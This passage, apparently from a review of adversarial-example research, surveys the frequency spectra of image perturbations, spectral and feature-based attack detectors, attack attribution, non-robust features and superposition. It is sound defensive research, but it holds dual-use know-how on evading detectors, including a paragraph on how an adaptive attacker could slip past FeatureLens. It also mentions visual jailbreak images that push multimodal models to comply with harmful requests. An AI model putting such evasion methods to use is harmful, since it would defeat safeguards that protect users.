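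There is also a mathematical reason to study single waves. A convolutional layer applies the same small filter at every position. Ignoring the activation function and the edges of the image, a wave leaves such a layer with the same frequency, only stronger or weaker. In *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks*, Tsuzuku and Sato (2018) proved that for a stack of such layers, the input change with the largest effect can be a single wave, mixed across the colour channels in some proportion.

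Real networks are not linear, so Tsuzuku and Sato tested the idea by adding the same wave to many images. The attacker only has to choose the wave's frequency, and can do so using only the network's predicted labels. With changes of 10/255 per pixel value, one wave altered the predicted label of around 40% of images for various architectures, and with 20/255, around 70%. The most damaging frequencies were often in the middle of the range, an early sign that the high-frequency hypothesis was too simple.

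### Why filtering fails

In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) measured the spectra of adversarial perturbations. They ran PGD on every test image, subtracted the clean image from each successful adversarial example, and averaged the magnitudes of the differences' Fourier coefficients.

For a model trained only on clean images, the average spectrum of the perturbations was roughly flat, with low and high frequencies about equally strong. A flat spectrum has much more high-frequency energy than a photograph does, so the hypothesis was right only in a relative sense. For an adversarially trained model, the perturbations had mostly low frequencies and their spectrum resembled that of natural images.

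Yin and colleagues also measured which frequencies a model is sensitive to. They added one wave at a time to 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, each with an L2 norm of 4, and recorded the error rate. The naturally trained model was highly sensitive to waves of all but the lowest frequencies, so a filter that removes the highest frequencies leaves an attacker with many other harmful waves to combine. They therefore concluded that one should not expect JPEG compression, or any other removal of fine detail, to withstand worst-case perturbations.

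Huang, Lin and colleagues later confirmed this prediction in *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023). They trained a network on CIFAR-10 images that kept only the lowest-frequency quarter of their coefficients. It classified 92.0% of clean test images correctly, against 94.4% for an ordinary network, so it hardly needed the fine detail. Under a 20-step PGD attack its accuracy fell to 0.05%, compared with 51.7% for an adversarially trained network. Most of the perturbation's energy had moved into the low frequencies that the network relied on.

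Yin and colleagues also warned about measurements like their own. They considered the statistics of adversarial perturbations ill-defined, because the statistics depend on how the attacker constructs the perturbation, and they blamed this for many false claims of detection.

### Spectra that change with the dataset and the model

The high-frequency hypothesis depended heavily on the choice of dataset. *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* (Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2021) compared CIFAR-10 with ImageNet and TinyImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet. It used the discrete cosine transform, a close relative of the Fourier transform, to examine the gradient with respect to the perturbation, which shows how strongly each frequency affects the network's top score.

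Maiya and colleagues found that, for naturally trained networks under PGD, the gradient tended towards high frequencies on CIFAR-10 but lay in the low to middle range on the other two datasets. Adversarial training shifted it to lower frequencies on CIFAR-10 and narrowed its frequency range on the others. The results were similar with other architectures, other image sizes and L2-bounded attacks.

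They checked the result by confining the attack to one frequency at a time. On CIFAR-10, high-frequency attacks succeeded most often against naturally trained networks and low-frequency ones against adversarially trained networks. This reversal did not occur on TinyImageNet or ImageNet, where adversarial training helped at every frequency.

A third experiment suggests why the datasets differ. Maiya and colleagues trained networks on images from which they had randomly deleted 90% of the lowest quarter of frequencies, and tested them on normal images. Accuracy fell by about 2% on CIFAR-10, 10% on TinyImageNet and 35% on ImageNet. A network that can do without low frequencies presumably relies more on high ones, so a gradient-based attack will put the perturbation's energy there.

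Huang and colleagues found that a perturbation's spectrum depends on the model as well as the dataset. On the same CIFAR-10 images, PGD produced clearly different spectra for the naturally trained network, the low-frequency network and the adversarially trained one. They also split perturbations for naturally trained networks into coarse and fine parts and added each part to the image separately. The fine part did more damage on CIFAR-10, and the coarse part did more on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes instead of ten, but its images are the same size as those in CIFAR-10, so image size alone cannot explain the difference.

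In 2024, *Towards a Novel Perspective on Adversarial Examples Driven by Frequency* still described the findings as contradictory, citing both evidence that networks are most vulnerable at high frequencies and successful attacks that use only low ones. Much of the contradiction disappears if an attack puts its energy at the frequencies to which the particular model is sensitive. In that case, no fixed frequency band can serve as a general sign of attack.

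Some of the high-frequency energy also comes from the way the attack is computed. The fast gradient sign method and the usual form of PGD replace each component of the gradient with its sign. This turns a smooth wave into a square wave, whose sharp edges add high frequencies. Maiya and colleagues noted that this step moves some low-frequency content into high frequencies. That extra content isn't necessary to cause the network's error.

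### Reading the spectrum of a single image

A defender cannot compute the spectrum of the perturbation, but can compute that of the incoming image. Harder, Pfreundt and colleagues (2021), in *SpectralDefense*, built a detector from it as follows:

1. They attacked the CIFAR-10 test images that a VGG-16 network labelled correctly, and kept each successful adversarial example with its clean original. This gave about 8,000 pairs.
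2. They computed the Fourier transform of each colour channel, which gives 3,072 coefficients per image.
3. They kept the magnitudes and discarded the phases.
4. They trained a logistic regression, which gives each magnitude a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability of attack.

Each attack had its own detector. The AUC was nearly 1.00 for the fast gradient sign method and 0.98 for both PGD and the basic iterative method, a similar attack without a random start, but only 0.61 for DeepFool and 0.56 for the Carlini-Wagner attack. Detectors that used the phases instead of the magnitudes performed close to chance on every attack.

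Detectors trained on one of the first three attacks also recognised the other two, with AUCs of at least 0.97. Detectors trained on either DeepFool or the Carlini-Wagner attack and tested on the other had AUCs of 0.55 and 0.59. Harder and colleagues did not test transfer between these two groups, although Metzen and colleagues had found the clearest failures of transfer between attacks of different kinds.

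They located the signal in the middle frequencies. When they restricted the detector for the basic iterative method to a quarter of the frequency range, its AUC was at least 0.98 for either middle quarter and below 0.60 for either outer one. The description of these frequencies as "middle" may partly reflect how the coefficients are ordered. For real-valued pixels, the second half of the coefficients mirrors the first, so if the quarters follow the standard order, the middle two contain high frequencies and the outer two contain low ones.

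Harder and colleagues took the Fourier transform of the outputs of several network layers and used the phases to detect the two attacks that the input detector missed. The AUC rose to 0.92 for DeepFool and 0.93 for the Carlini-Wagner attack. When they used magnitudes, DeepFool was easier to detect in deeper layers, with an AUC of 0.62 in the first layers and 0.95 in the last. The basic iterative method was already easy to detect at the input. They did not determine how well either detector would work against an attacker who knew about it.

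In *Frequency Centric Defense Mechanisms against Adversarial Examples*, Shah, Raval and colleagues (2021) gave a convolutional network both magnitude and phase, along with the image's local entropy, which measures how disorderly the pixel values are around each point. The table compares accuracies on test sets of clean and adversarial images, where guessing would give about 50%.

| Detector and dataset | Fast gradient sign | PGD | DeepFool | Carlini-Wagner |
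|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harder and colleagues, input magnitudes, CIFAR-10 | 98.1% | 93.6% | 58.0% | 54.7% |
| Harder and colleagues, phases in the layers, CIFAR-10 | 97.0% | 96.9% | 86.1% | 86.8% |
| Shah and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 99.5% | 99.2% | 72.6% | 62.6% |
| Shah and colleagues, ImageNet | 98.8% | 96.7% | 51.8% | 50.7% |

Shah and colleagues report higher figures for the two simple attacks than for the two sophisticated ones on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with a wider gap on ImageNet, where the images are larger. Their results are often summarized as 99% on the simple attacks and 50% on the sophisticated ones, but the first figure is for CIFAR-10 and the second is for ImageNet.

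They attributed the failures to the small size of the perturbations. Relative to image brightness, the Carlini-Wagner perturbations were about 18 times smaller than those of the fast gradient sign method on CIFAR-10, and about 150 times smaller on ImageNet. An attack that minimises the total change can alter each pixel much less when the image has more pixels.

The sizes of the perturbations support this explanation. Both studies allowed changes of up to 0.03 per value. On CIFAR-10, a perturbation that changes every value by that much has about ten times the L2 norm, and so about a hundred times the energy, of the average Carlini-Wagner perturbation in the 2017 retest. The input detectors were good at recognising attacks that change every pixel by the maximum allowed, but an attack can fool the network without doing that.

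Shah and colleagues instead trained an autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild its input, to remove the perturbations from images. With all three kinds of feature, it restored the correct label for 69% to 80% of adversarial ImageNet images, depending on the attack.

### AutoAttack and the size of the budget

In *Detecting AutoAttack Perturbations in the Frequency Domain*, Lorenz, Harder and colleagues (2021) applied the input-spectrum method to AutoAttack. They reported detection of 100% on CIFAR-10 and 99.3% on ImageNet at a perturbation budget of 8/255.

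Those figures are the shares of adversarial images caught and don't count false positives. Lorenz and colleagues also reported F1 scores of 0.98 on CIFAR-10 and 0.87 on ImageNet. F1 penalises both missed attacks and false positives, and its maximum is 1. If half of the test images were clean, these scores imply false-positive rates of about 4% and 29%. A second detector, which also used the outputs of the network's layers, did better on ImageNet, missing 1.3% of attacks with an implied false-positive rate of about 5%.

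AutoAttack runs its four attacks in turn, each only on the images where the earlier ones failed. On an undefended network, the first attack, a version of PGD, probably succeeds on nearly every image, so the headline results mostly measure detection of PGD.

Lorenz and colleagues ran the four attacks separately on CIFAR-10. The input detector's F1 scores were 0.94 and 0.91 for the two versions of PGD, 0.64 for Square Attack, and 0.60 for FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that works. Flagging every image in a balanced test set would score 0.67.

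An attacker who knows nothing about the detector can also evade it by using a smaller perturbation budget. On ImageNet, AutoAttack still fooled the network on 99.9% of images with a budget of 1/255. The input detector missed 44% of these attacks and, by the same calculation as before, flagged about 55% of clean images, which is no better than guessing. Reducing the budget works less well on CIFAR-10, where AutoAttack succeeded on only 49.6% of images at 1/255.

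Some researchers tried to avoid relying on known attacks by learning from clean images alone. *A general metric for identifying adversarial images* (2018) proposes a test that treats each colour channel as a matrix and examines its singular values. A perturbation cannot shift any of these values by more than its own largest singular value. It therefore hardly affects the large ones, which carry most of the picture, but it can change the smallest ones greatly. The test computes a quantity from the small values and flags images for which it falls outside the normal range for clean images.

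The test flagged about 10% of clean images, every adversarial MNIST digit, and between 78% and 90% of adversarial CIFAR-10 images. The perfect MNIST score is probably due to the digits' blank margins, which also produced the principal-component result. A digit with empty rows and columns has some singular values of exactly zero, and any change to the margin can make them positive.

The claim that the result doesn't depend on the attack is also based on only three similar attacks: the fast gradient sign method, PGD and a version with momentum. All three take steps along the gradient within a fixed L-infinity budget. The test failed on extremely small perturbations, as expected from the reasoning behind it.

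### FeatureLens

The detector in *FeatureLens* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) combines many simple measurements of the incoming image, 51 numbers in all, and does not use the model it protects.

| Group | Number of features | What they measure |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | 9 | Shares of energy in low, middle and high bands; strength and concentration of the high band; entropy, contrast and shape of the spectrum |
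| Brightness changes | 39 | Average, spread and entropy of the differences between neighbouring pixels, and how many point in each of 36 directions |
| Edges and texture | 2 | Density of edges, and average response to striped filters of several widths and angles |
| Distance from clean images | 1 | A maximum mean discrepancy between the image and a reference set |

A small classifier then combines the numbers. Yang and colleagues tried a support vector machine, a neural network with two hidden layers, and XGBoost, which sums the outputs of many small decision trees. The classifiers have 1,000 to 30,000 parameters, while a typical deep detector has roughly a million. The most influential features included the share of energy in the middle band and the entropy of the spectrum, although the design started from the idea that attacks amplify high frequencies.

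The adversarial images came from four sources: the fast gradient sign method, PGD, the Carlini-Wagner attack and DAmageNet, a ready-made collection based on ImageNet. The set for each source had 3,000 adversarial and 3,000 clean images. When training and test images came from the same source, accuracy was between 97.8% and 99.9%.

The more informative tests used images from a source absent from the detector's training data. In these tests, XGBoost classified 95.2% of images correctly on average, with an AUC of 0.99. Two recent detectors that Yang and colleagues ran for comparison averaged between 82% and 86%. XGBoost's average was lowest, at 92.4%, when it was trained on fast-gradient-sign images, and highest, at 98.1%, when it was trained on DAmageNet. (The paper describes DAmageNet as reserved for testing, but its results include detectors trained on it.) Apart from the comparison detectors,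 the lowest accuracy in any single test was 86.2%, for the neural network trained on Carlini-Wagner images and tested on DAmageNet.

Accuracy fell more than AUC on attacks that were not in the training data. XGBoost trained on Carlini-Wagner images was 89.8% accurate on DAmageNet, with an AUC of 0.99. It ranked the images almost perfectly, but the cutoff it had learned from one attack did not suit the other. A defender could reset the cutoff using clean images alone, by choosing an acceptable false-positive rate, and testing the method at that cutoff would be fairer.

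Yang and colleagues also tested their detector on visual jailbreaks, which are images altered to make a model that accepts both text and images comply with harmful requests. Accuracy was 98.2% with no limit on the perturbation, 92.4% with a limit of 32/255 and 86.8% with a limit of 16/255, which is still twice the usual limit for CIFAR-10. Like earlier detectors, this one is less accurate on smaller perturbations.

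XGBoost detected the Carlini-Wagner attack with a surprisingly high 99.7% accuracy, although earlier detectors based on the input spectrum had barely beaten chance. The additional features may explain some of the gap. The attack's settings also matter, because it produces larger perturbations when set to cause more confident errors. Differences in how the clean and adversarial images were resized or saved could also have contributed, since a detector can learn those as easily as it learns the attack. Running the clean images through the same processing, without adding a perturbation, would show whether this happened.

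The paper also offers a proof that the features separate clean from adversarial images. The proof shows that if a perturbation moves an image far enough in feature space, a straight boundary can separate the altered image from its original. But it builds that boundary from the clean image and its altered copy, so each pair may need a different one. A detector needs a single boundary that works for all images without access to the originals. The proof also assumes that the movement exceeds the normal variation among clean images, which is most of what it would have to establish.

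None of the attacks in these tests took the detector into account, and an attacker who knew about it could probably evade it. For small perturbations, keeping 51 smooth measurements constant rules out at most 51 independent directions. A photograph with 150,528 values leaves at least 150,477 other directions, and the attack would fail only if nearly all of the model's gradient lay in the excluded ones. The attack would take some care to build, because some of the features, such as the edge count, are not smooth and decision trees have no useful gradient, but attackers had already evaded earlier detectors that posed similar difficulties.

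### Recognising the attack algorithm

If detectors mostly learn how particular attacks work, a classifier should be able to tell the attacks apart. Souri, Khorramshahi and colleagues (2021), in *Identification of Attack-Specific Signatures in Adversarial Examples*, tested this on CIFAR-10 with PGD, DeepFool, two versions of the Carlini-Wagner attack and a patch attack that changes one small square. They made the perturbations on four networks with several settings, then trained a classifier to assign each image to one of the five attacks or to the clean class.

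Souri and colleagues tested a classifier that identifies which attack, if any, was used on an image. It was right 57.55% of the time from the image alone, and 94.23% of the time when it was also given the true perturbation. The attacks clearly leave different marks, but much of the difference is hard to detect from the image alone. Clean images were the hardest class. The classifier recognised only 12% of them from the image alone, so it would have been useless for detecting attacks.

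Souri and colleagues then trained a second network to estimate the perturbation from the image. It rebuilds a clean version of the image, and subtracting this from the input gives the estimate. Using the estimate instead of the true perturbation, the classifier again reached 94.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and recognised all the clean images. On Tiny ImageNet, whose photographs are more varied, it reached 85.5%, compared with 59.4% from the image alone and 95.7% with the true perturbation.

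The estimate comes entirely from the image, so the image must already have contained the information that the first classifier failed to extract. Similarly, one of Metzen and colleagues' detectors had missed a pattern that another could find. But Souri and colleagues tested only attacks that had also appeared in training, and they presented their method as a way to study attacks, not as a defence.

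The attacks also affected different parts of the network. Souri and colleagues measured which filters contributed most to each error, relative to their normal behaviour. These filters were mostly in the last layers for PGD, the L2 version of the Carlini-Wagner attack and the patch attack, but in earlier layers for DeepFool. A detector that monitors one part of the network may therefore work much better on some attacks than on others.

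Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering Distortion Differences*, grouped attacks by whether they require the model's gradients, its scores or only its labels. They used only photographs on which every attack under comparison had succeeded, so that a picture's subject could not indicate which attack had been used. An ordinary image classifier identified the group with 97.4% accuracy in one test with L-infinity attacks, where AutoAttack represented the gradient-based group, and with 83.4% accuracy on L2 attacks.

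Adding clean images as another class lowered accuracy for the L2 attacks, so these attacks were harder to tell from clean images than from one another. Wang and colleagues attributed this to the smaller changes that L2 attacks make to each pixel.

Wang and colleagues also looked for the causes of the marks. In a picture of a horse, 96.4% of the Carlini-Wagner perturbation lay within a box around the animal, compared with 69.3% for ZOO, which estimates gradients from the model's scores, and 79.5% for the Boundary attack, which uses only labels. A sample of 50 images showed the same tendency. They suspected that the Carlini-Wagner perturbation concentrates on the object because the attack uses exact gradients and starts from the original image. The concentration became less obvious when they used estimated gradients or a random starting point instead.

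That small experiment shows that a pattern can identify an attack algorithm without being necessary to fool the model. An attack's designer decides where the search starts, how it finds a direction, which norm limits the perturbation and when the search stops. Each choice can leave a regular trace that a network can learn to recognise. But a perturbation only has to move the image across a decision boundary to cause an error. A different algorithm can do that without leaving the same trace, as DeepFool did when it escaped detectors that recognised PGD almost perfectly.

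The ability to tell attacks apart neither rules out a mark common to all of them nor provides evidence for one. It also means that a detector trained on a handful of attacks can score very well by learning the marks particular to each.

If there were only a few kinds of attack, training on one representative of each might still be enough. Puccetti, Zoppi and Ceccarelli (2024), in *On Attacks (Dis)Similarities to Test Adversarial Defense*, tried to find such groups. They ran 12 attacks with many settings on 100 CIFAR-10 images and two networks, which gave 22,200 adversarial images for each network. They then looked for clusters using 12 measures of each perturbation, including the usual norms and several measures of image quality.

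Two sets of related attacks formed clusters, one containing the fast gradient sign method, the basic iterative method and PGD, and the other containing two attacks that use only labels. Most of the other attacks did not cluster consistently. Some attacks with similar formulas did not cluster together, and the groups changed with the network and the analysis.

Puccetti and colleagues also asked whether a detector's success on one attack predicts its success on another. They tested two detectors, feature squeezing and MagNet, which measures how well an autoencoder can rebuild the image, each with a false-positive rate of about 2%. Across all settings, feature squeezing caught 100% of PGD images, 4% of DeepFool images and 12% of images from HopSkipJump, a label-only attack. Some of the PGD perturbations were very large. For several attacks, including PGD, neither detector's results could be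 predicted from its results on other attacks. Puccetti and colleagues concluded that leaving attacks out of a test makes its results less valid.

These findings do not contradict those of Souri and colleagues. Twelve summary measures discard most of the detail in a perturbation, and a trained network can use differences that the measures miss. But marks that only a trained network can recognise give little help in predicting how the next attack will behave.

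### Working backwards from an attack

Marks of this kind can be useful after an attack even if they are unreliable for detecting one. Wang and colleagues suggested that identifying the type of attack would tell a defender what information had leaked. An attack based on gradients implies that the attacker had the model's parameters or a good substitute, while one based on labels implies access only to the model's answers. They also describe earlier work on estimating the settings of a fast-gradient-sign or PGD attack from the altered image, and other work on inferring the attacker's target label from a series of queries.

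A perturbation also carries information about the model it was made for. Huang and colleagues found that spectra differed between naturally trained, low-frequency and adversarially trained networks, which suggests that one could infer at least how the target was trained. But if the attacker computed the gradients on a substitute model, the spectrum would reflect the substitute's sensitivities and could lead investigators to the wrong model.

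## Perturbations as features the model uses, 2019–2026

Most of the detectors described so far look for something in a perturbed image that ordinary images lack. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that perturbations may not contain any such thing. In their account, photographs contain faint patterns that people don't notice but that predict the label well. Networks learn to use these patterns, and an attack replaces those of the right class with those of a wrong one.

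### Patterns that predict the label but break easily

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number. For two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, they scale each feature so that its average is zero. A feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

average of y · f(x) > 0

It is robust if this still holds when an attacker chooses the worst allowed perturbation for every image:

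average of [lowest value of y · f(x + δ) within the budget] > 0

A useful but non-robust feature predicts the label on clean images and fails under attack. In Communications of the ACM's *Malevolent Machine Learning*, Ilyas gives a dog's floppy ear as an example of a robust feature, because it still indicates a dog after small pixel changes. A very faint texture may indicate a dog just as reliably, but tiny changes can hide it or make it resemble the texture of another class.

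Suppose a measure of ear shape is +1 for dogs and −1 for cats, a measure of texture is +0.05 for dogs and −0.05 for cats, and an attacker can shift either by 0.1. Both measures identify the class perfectly on clean images, so standard training does not favor ear shape over texture. The attacker can lower a dog's ear measure only to 0.9, but can move its texture measure from +0.05 to −0.05, the normal value for a cat.

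Ilyas and colleagues also analyzed a case in which each class follows a Gaussian distribution. The best classifier measures differences by Mahalanobis distance, but the limit on the attacker's perturbation is set in L2 distance. In a direction in which the data hardly vary, a small L2 step is a large Mahalanobis step. The more the two measures differ, the more vulnerable the classifier is. Adversarial training makes the classifier less sensitive in such directions, even though they help it classify clean data.

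### Learning from images with the wrong labels

To test whether perturbations contain useful features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which every label looks wrong to a person. For each training image, they chose a target class and computed a small perturbation that made an ordinary network assign the image to that class. They then labelled the perturbed image with the target class, so a picture that still looked like a dog might be labelled "cat". Finally, they trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on clean photographs with correct labels.

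They chose the targets either at random, which makes an image's visible content almost unrelated to its label, or by a fixed rule, such as labelling every dog "cat". The fixed rule makes the visible content misleading, because a network that learned from it would also call clean dogs cats. The table gives the accuracy on clean test images. Restricted ImageNet is a subset of ImageNet with a few broad classes.

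| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The perturbations on CIFAR-10 had an L2 size of at most 0.5. Under the fixed rule, the new network scored far above the 10% expected from guessing, although every visible cue pointed to a wrong answer. The perturbations must therefore have contained information that also helps to classify natural images.

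The same idea explains why perturbations transfer between networks. Two networks trained on similar data probably learn some of the same non-robust features, so a perturbation that changes those features affects both. Ilyas and colleagues trained five kinds of network on the fixed-rule images. The kinds that learned most from these images were also the ones that the original perturbations fooled most often.

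In a companion experiment, they tried to remove the non-robust features instead. They altered an unrelated image until its activations in the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network matched those of a given training image. A network trained in the ordinary way on such images was fairly robust. When they used an ordinary network to build the images, the network trained on them was accurate on clean images but had almost no robustness.

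*Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) applies the distinction to medicine. On a dataset of organ scans, it finds that the gradients of a robust classifier follow the anatomy more closely than those of a non-robust one.

### Objections and replies

The online journal *Distill* published several responses in August 2019. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical study, notes that even initially sceptical researchers replicated and extended the result. But they questioned what it meant.

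Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, suspected that the perturbations contained weak traces of ordinary, visible features. He trained a linear classifier that could use only ten features, all provably robust. After training on the random-target images, it classified 23.5% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, so robust features may account for part of the 63.3% in the table. After training on the fixed-rule images, it scored 6.8%, which is worse than guessing. The table's 43.7% for fixed-rule images is therefore better evidence for non-robust features than the 63.3% for random-target images.

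Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, showed that a network can learn from unperturbed images with wrong labels. He trained a network briefly, to 63.1% accuracy, and used it to label the CIFAR-10 training images. He kept only the 18,768 images it mislabelled, along with the labels it gave them. A new network trained on these reached 49.7% accuracy on the test set. Wallace argued that the labels carry information the first network had learned, and that the relabelling experiment with perturbed images is a special case of this.

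In their *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues answered that such leakage is a transfer of features, which is what they had claimed. A half-trained network might label a horse on grass "frog" because frogs often appear against green. The label is wrong, but a network trained on it still learns a real association. Wallace's labels also came from a network's predictions, so they contained information about that network. The random or fixed-rule labels in the relabelling experiment contained none, so the information can only have come through the perturbations, which favours Ilyas and colleagues.

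The reply with the most bearing on detection was Nakkiran's *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (2019). Nakkiran looked for perturbations that fool one network without using features that other networks share. He trained ten further networks from different random starting points, and at each step of the attack he lowered the sum

attacked network's loss for the wrong class + the ten networks' average loss for the right class

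The table compares his method with ordinary PGD on CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value. The last column repeats the fixed-rule experiment.

| Attack | Fools the attacked network | Transfers to a new network | Clean accuracy after training on the perturbed images |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% |
| Nakkiran's method | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% |

The 2.5% is below chance because the new network learned from the visible content. It gave 75.9% of clean images the label that the rule had assigned to their class. His perturbations worked almost as well as PGD's on the network they were made for, but another network learned almost nothing about the target class from them.

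Nakkiran also built a dataset that he argued has no non-robust features. Each image is a black or white square with a little pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple linear rule can separate black from white even if an attacker changes every pixel by 0.9, on a scale where the two colours are 2 apart. But overfitting made the network he trained vulnerable. Once it had memorised the wrong labels too, changes of 0.01 per pixel were enough to flip its answer on almost every test image.

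Engstrom and colleagues accepted these results. They said they had meant only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, so repairing the flaws in a model would not be enough to remove all adversarial examples. They added that the failure of Nakkiran's perturbations to transfer supports their explanation of why other perturbations transfer. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) keeps the distinction and calls samples that do not directly use non-robust features "adversarial bugs".

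Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, questioned how useful the hidden patterns are. They altered random noise until an ordinary classifier's inner layers responded to it as they did to a real photograph. The resulting images still look like noise, but on Tiny ImageNet, a network trained on them with labels kept 65% of the accuracy it would have reached with normal images. Li and colleagues also trained a diffusion model, which learns without labels to remove noise from pictures. A simple classifier built on what that model had learned kept only 14%. When they made the images with an adversarially trained network instead, the figures were 88% for training with labels and 86% for the diffusion model.

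"Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features" concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts that suit one way of training, not real properties of the objects. It also found that networks trained on the supposedly robust images from Ilyas and colleagues' companion experiment had little robustness under AutoAttack, which weakens that experiment. The relabelling experiment still stands, because a shortcut can help a network predict labels without being a real property of the object.

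### Recognisable content

Perturbations for single images usually look like noise even when enlarged, but researchers have found recognisable shapes by combining many cases. In *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, Park, Wei and colleagues (2021) used PGD to find one perturbation that pushes many photographs towards a chosen class, such as "bird". When magnified, these targeted universal perturbations showed what looked like dog and cat heads, birds, mushrooms and the outlines of cars.

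Park and colleagues cut 64 random patches out of a perturbation and tested each on its own. The patches that most resembled the target class were the most effective. The universal perturbations also kept some of their effect when shifted sideways or up, while standard perturbations, each made for one image, did no better than chance when shifted by more than eight pixels.

Another network learned less from perturbations that people can recognise than from standard ones. Park and colleagues repeated the random-target experiment on ten broad classes from ImageNet. Standard perturbations gave 74.5% accuracy on clean images, and universal ones gave 23.2%. Perturbations computed over 16 images gave 34.3%, although clear shapes appeared only with about 64 images or more. Targeted universal perturbations were also less likely than standard ones to make another network predict the target class. Much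 of the information that networks can use evidently lies in the part of the perturbation that looks like noise and differs from image to image.

In *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023), Menn, Feng and colleagues suspected that each network's perturbation contains fragments of recognisable shapes hidden under noise that differs between networks. So for each of 200 ImageNet photographs, they made ten copies with slight random noise added, attacked every copy on each of 270 networks, and averaged the 2,700 perturbations.

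When the attack only had to cause an error of any kind, the averaged perturbation looked like a negative of the object in the photograph. Menn and colleagues call this the masking effect. Adding a faint negative of a shark to a picture of a shark reduces the contrast of the features that identify it. People who saw only the averaged perturbations from one iterative attack chose the photograph's class from a list of 20 with 80.7% accuracy, compared with 5% for guessing. VGG-16, a network not used to make the perturbations, had 56% accuracy on the averaged perturbations and 5.5% on perturbations from a single network.

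When the attack aimed at a particular class, the average of different networks' perturbations added features of that class, which is called the generation effect. A Siamese cat targeted as "tiger" acquired orange fur and stronger stripes, and a hen targeted as "cock" acquired a larger, redder crest. This worked best between similar classes. With dissimilar classes, such as a car and a snake, there are many ways to turn one into the other, and different networks' versions tend to cancel out in the average.

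The shapes also affected the networks' accuracy. Menn and colleagues gave every perturbation the same strength and tested four networks whose accuracy averaged 81.8% on the original photographs. Perturbing only the object reduced this to 32–37%, and perturbing only the background reduced it to 61–69%, although the background covered more of the picture.

Perturbations from different attacks became more alike after averaging. Within the object's outline, their cosine similarity was 0.13 to 0.31 for a single network and 0.43 to 0.64 for the averages, where 1 means the same direction. Two random directions among so many pixels would have a similarity close to 0, so even the single-network perturbations had something in common.

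This is some of the best evidence for a pattern shared by several attacks, but a detector cannot use this method, because the averaging requires the original photograph and many networks. Averaging also removes whatever is specific to each network, and Nakkiran's perturbations show that the network-specific part can be enough to cause an error.

### Storing more features than dimensions

The experiments above show that networks respond to patterns that look like noise, but not how they do so. One proposed mechanism is superposition, in which a network stores more features than a layer has dimensions. Each feature corresponds to a direction in the layer's activity. A layer with 20 dimensions can have only 20 mutually perpendicular directions, so if it stores 100 features, some of their directions must overlap. This overlap usually does little harm, because any one image activates only a few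 features.

The overlap means that activating one feature slightly activates others, which is called interference. If feature i has strength aᵢ and direction fᵢ (of length 1), the network reads the strength of feature t as

aₜ + Σ aᵢ (fᵢ · fₜ)

where the sum runs over all the other features. Suppose each of 99 other features overlaps with t by 0.2, some positively and some negatively. This is about the smallest typical overlap possible for 100 directions in 20 dimensions. In an ordinary image, one active feature of strength 1 changes the reading of t by 0.2, and the network can learn to ignore readings below, say, 0.3.

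An attacker can change all 99 features by only 0.02 each, choosing the signs so that every change raises the reading of feature t. Each change adds 0.02 × 0.2 = 0.004, for a total of about 0.4, which is over the threshold. The L2 size of the combined change is 0.02 × √99, or about 0.2. A change of the same size to feature t alone would raise the reading by only 0.2. As in the linear explanation of Goodfellow and colleagues, many negligible changes add up, but here superposition determines which changes matter.

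*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) tested the link between superposition and adversarial vulnerability on a toy model that compresses 100 features into 20 hidden units and then tries to reconstruct them. The model stores more features when they are rarely active, so Gorton and Lewis could control the amount of superposition by changing how often features occur. Vulnerability generally rose with superposition but dipped when the model arranged features in pairs pointing in opposite directions.

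They also ran the experiment in reverse and found that adversarial training reduced the number of features per dimension. In the models they compared, average interference between features was about twice as high without adversarial training as with it. Some robust models were more robust than their amount of superposition would suggest, so the arrangement of the features seems to matter as well as their number.

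The evidence is less direct for ResNet18, a standard image network, because nobody can list all the features it stores. Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders, which try to rebuild a layer's activity from a small number of learned features and should do worse when there is more superposition. The autoencoders rebuilt the activity of adversarially trained networks more accurately than that of normally trained ones, which suggests that robustness reduces superposition in real networks. Gorton and Lewis could not change the superposition in ResNet18 directly, so they could not show that it causes vulnerability there, or how much of the vulnerability it causes.

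### Predicting a perturbation from the network's layout

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, went further and predicted the perturbations themselves. Their simplest network receives evidence for several classes, compresses it into fewer dimensions and must name the class with the most evidence. If wᵢ is the direction the network uses for class i, the most efficient attack changes the evidence for each class in proportion to

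wᵢ · (w_new − w_old)

where "old" is the correct class and "new" the wrong one.

For example, suppose a network stores four classes in two dimensions, with cat opposite ship and dog opposite truck. Its score for cat is the evidence for cat minus the evidence for ship, and its score for dog is the evidence for dog minus the evidence for truck. To change the prediction from cat to dog, the formula lowers the evidence for cat and truck and raises the evidence for dog and ship, all by the same amount.

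| Class | Evidence before | Evidence after | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 11 | 9 | 11 | 7 |
| Dog | 6 | 8 | 4 | 8 |
| Ship | 0 | 2 | −11 | −7 |
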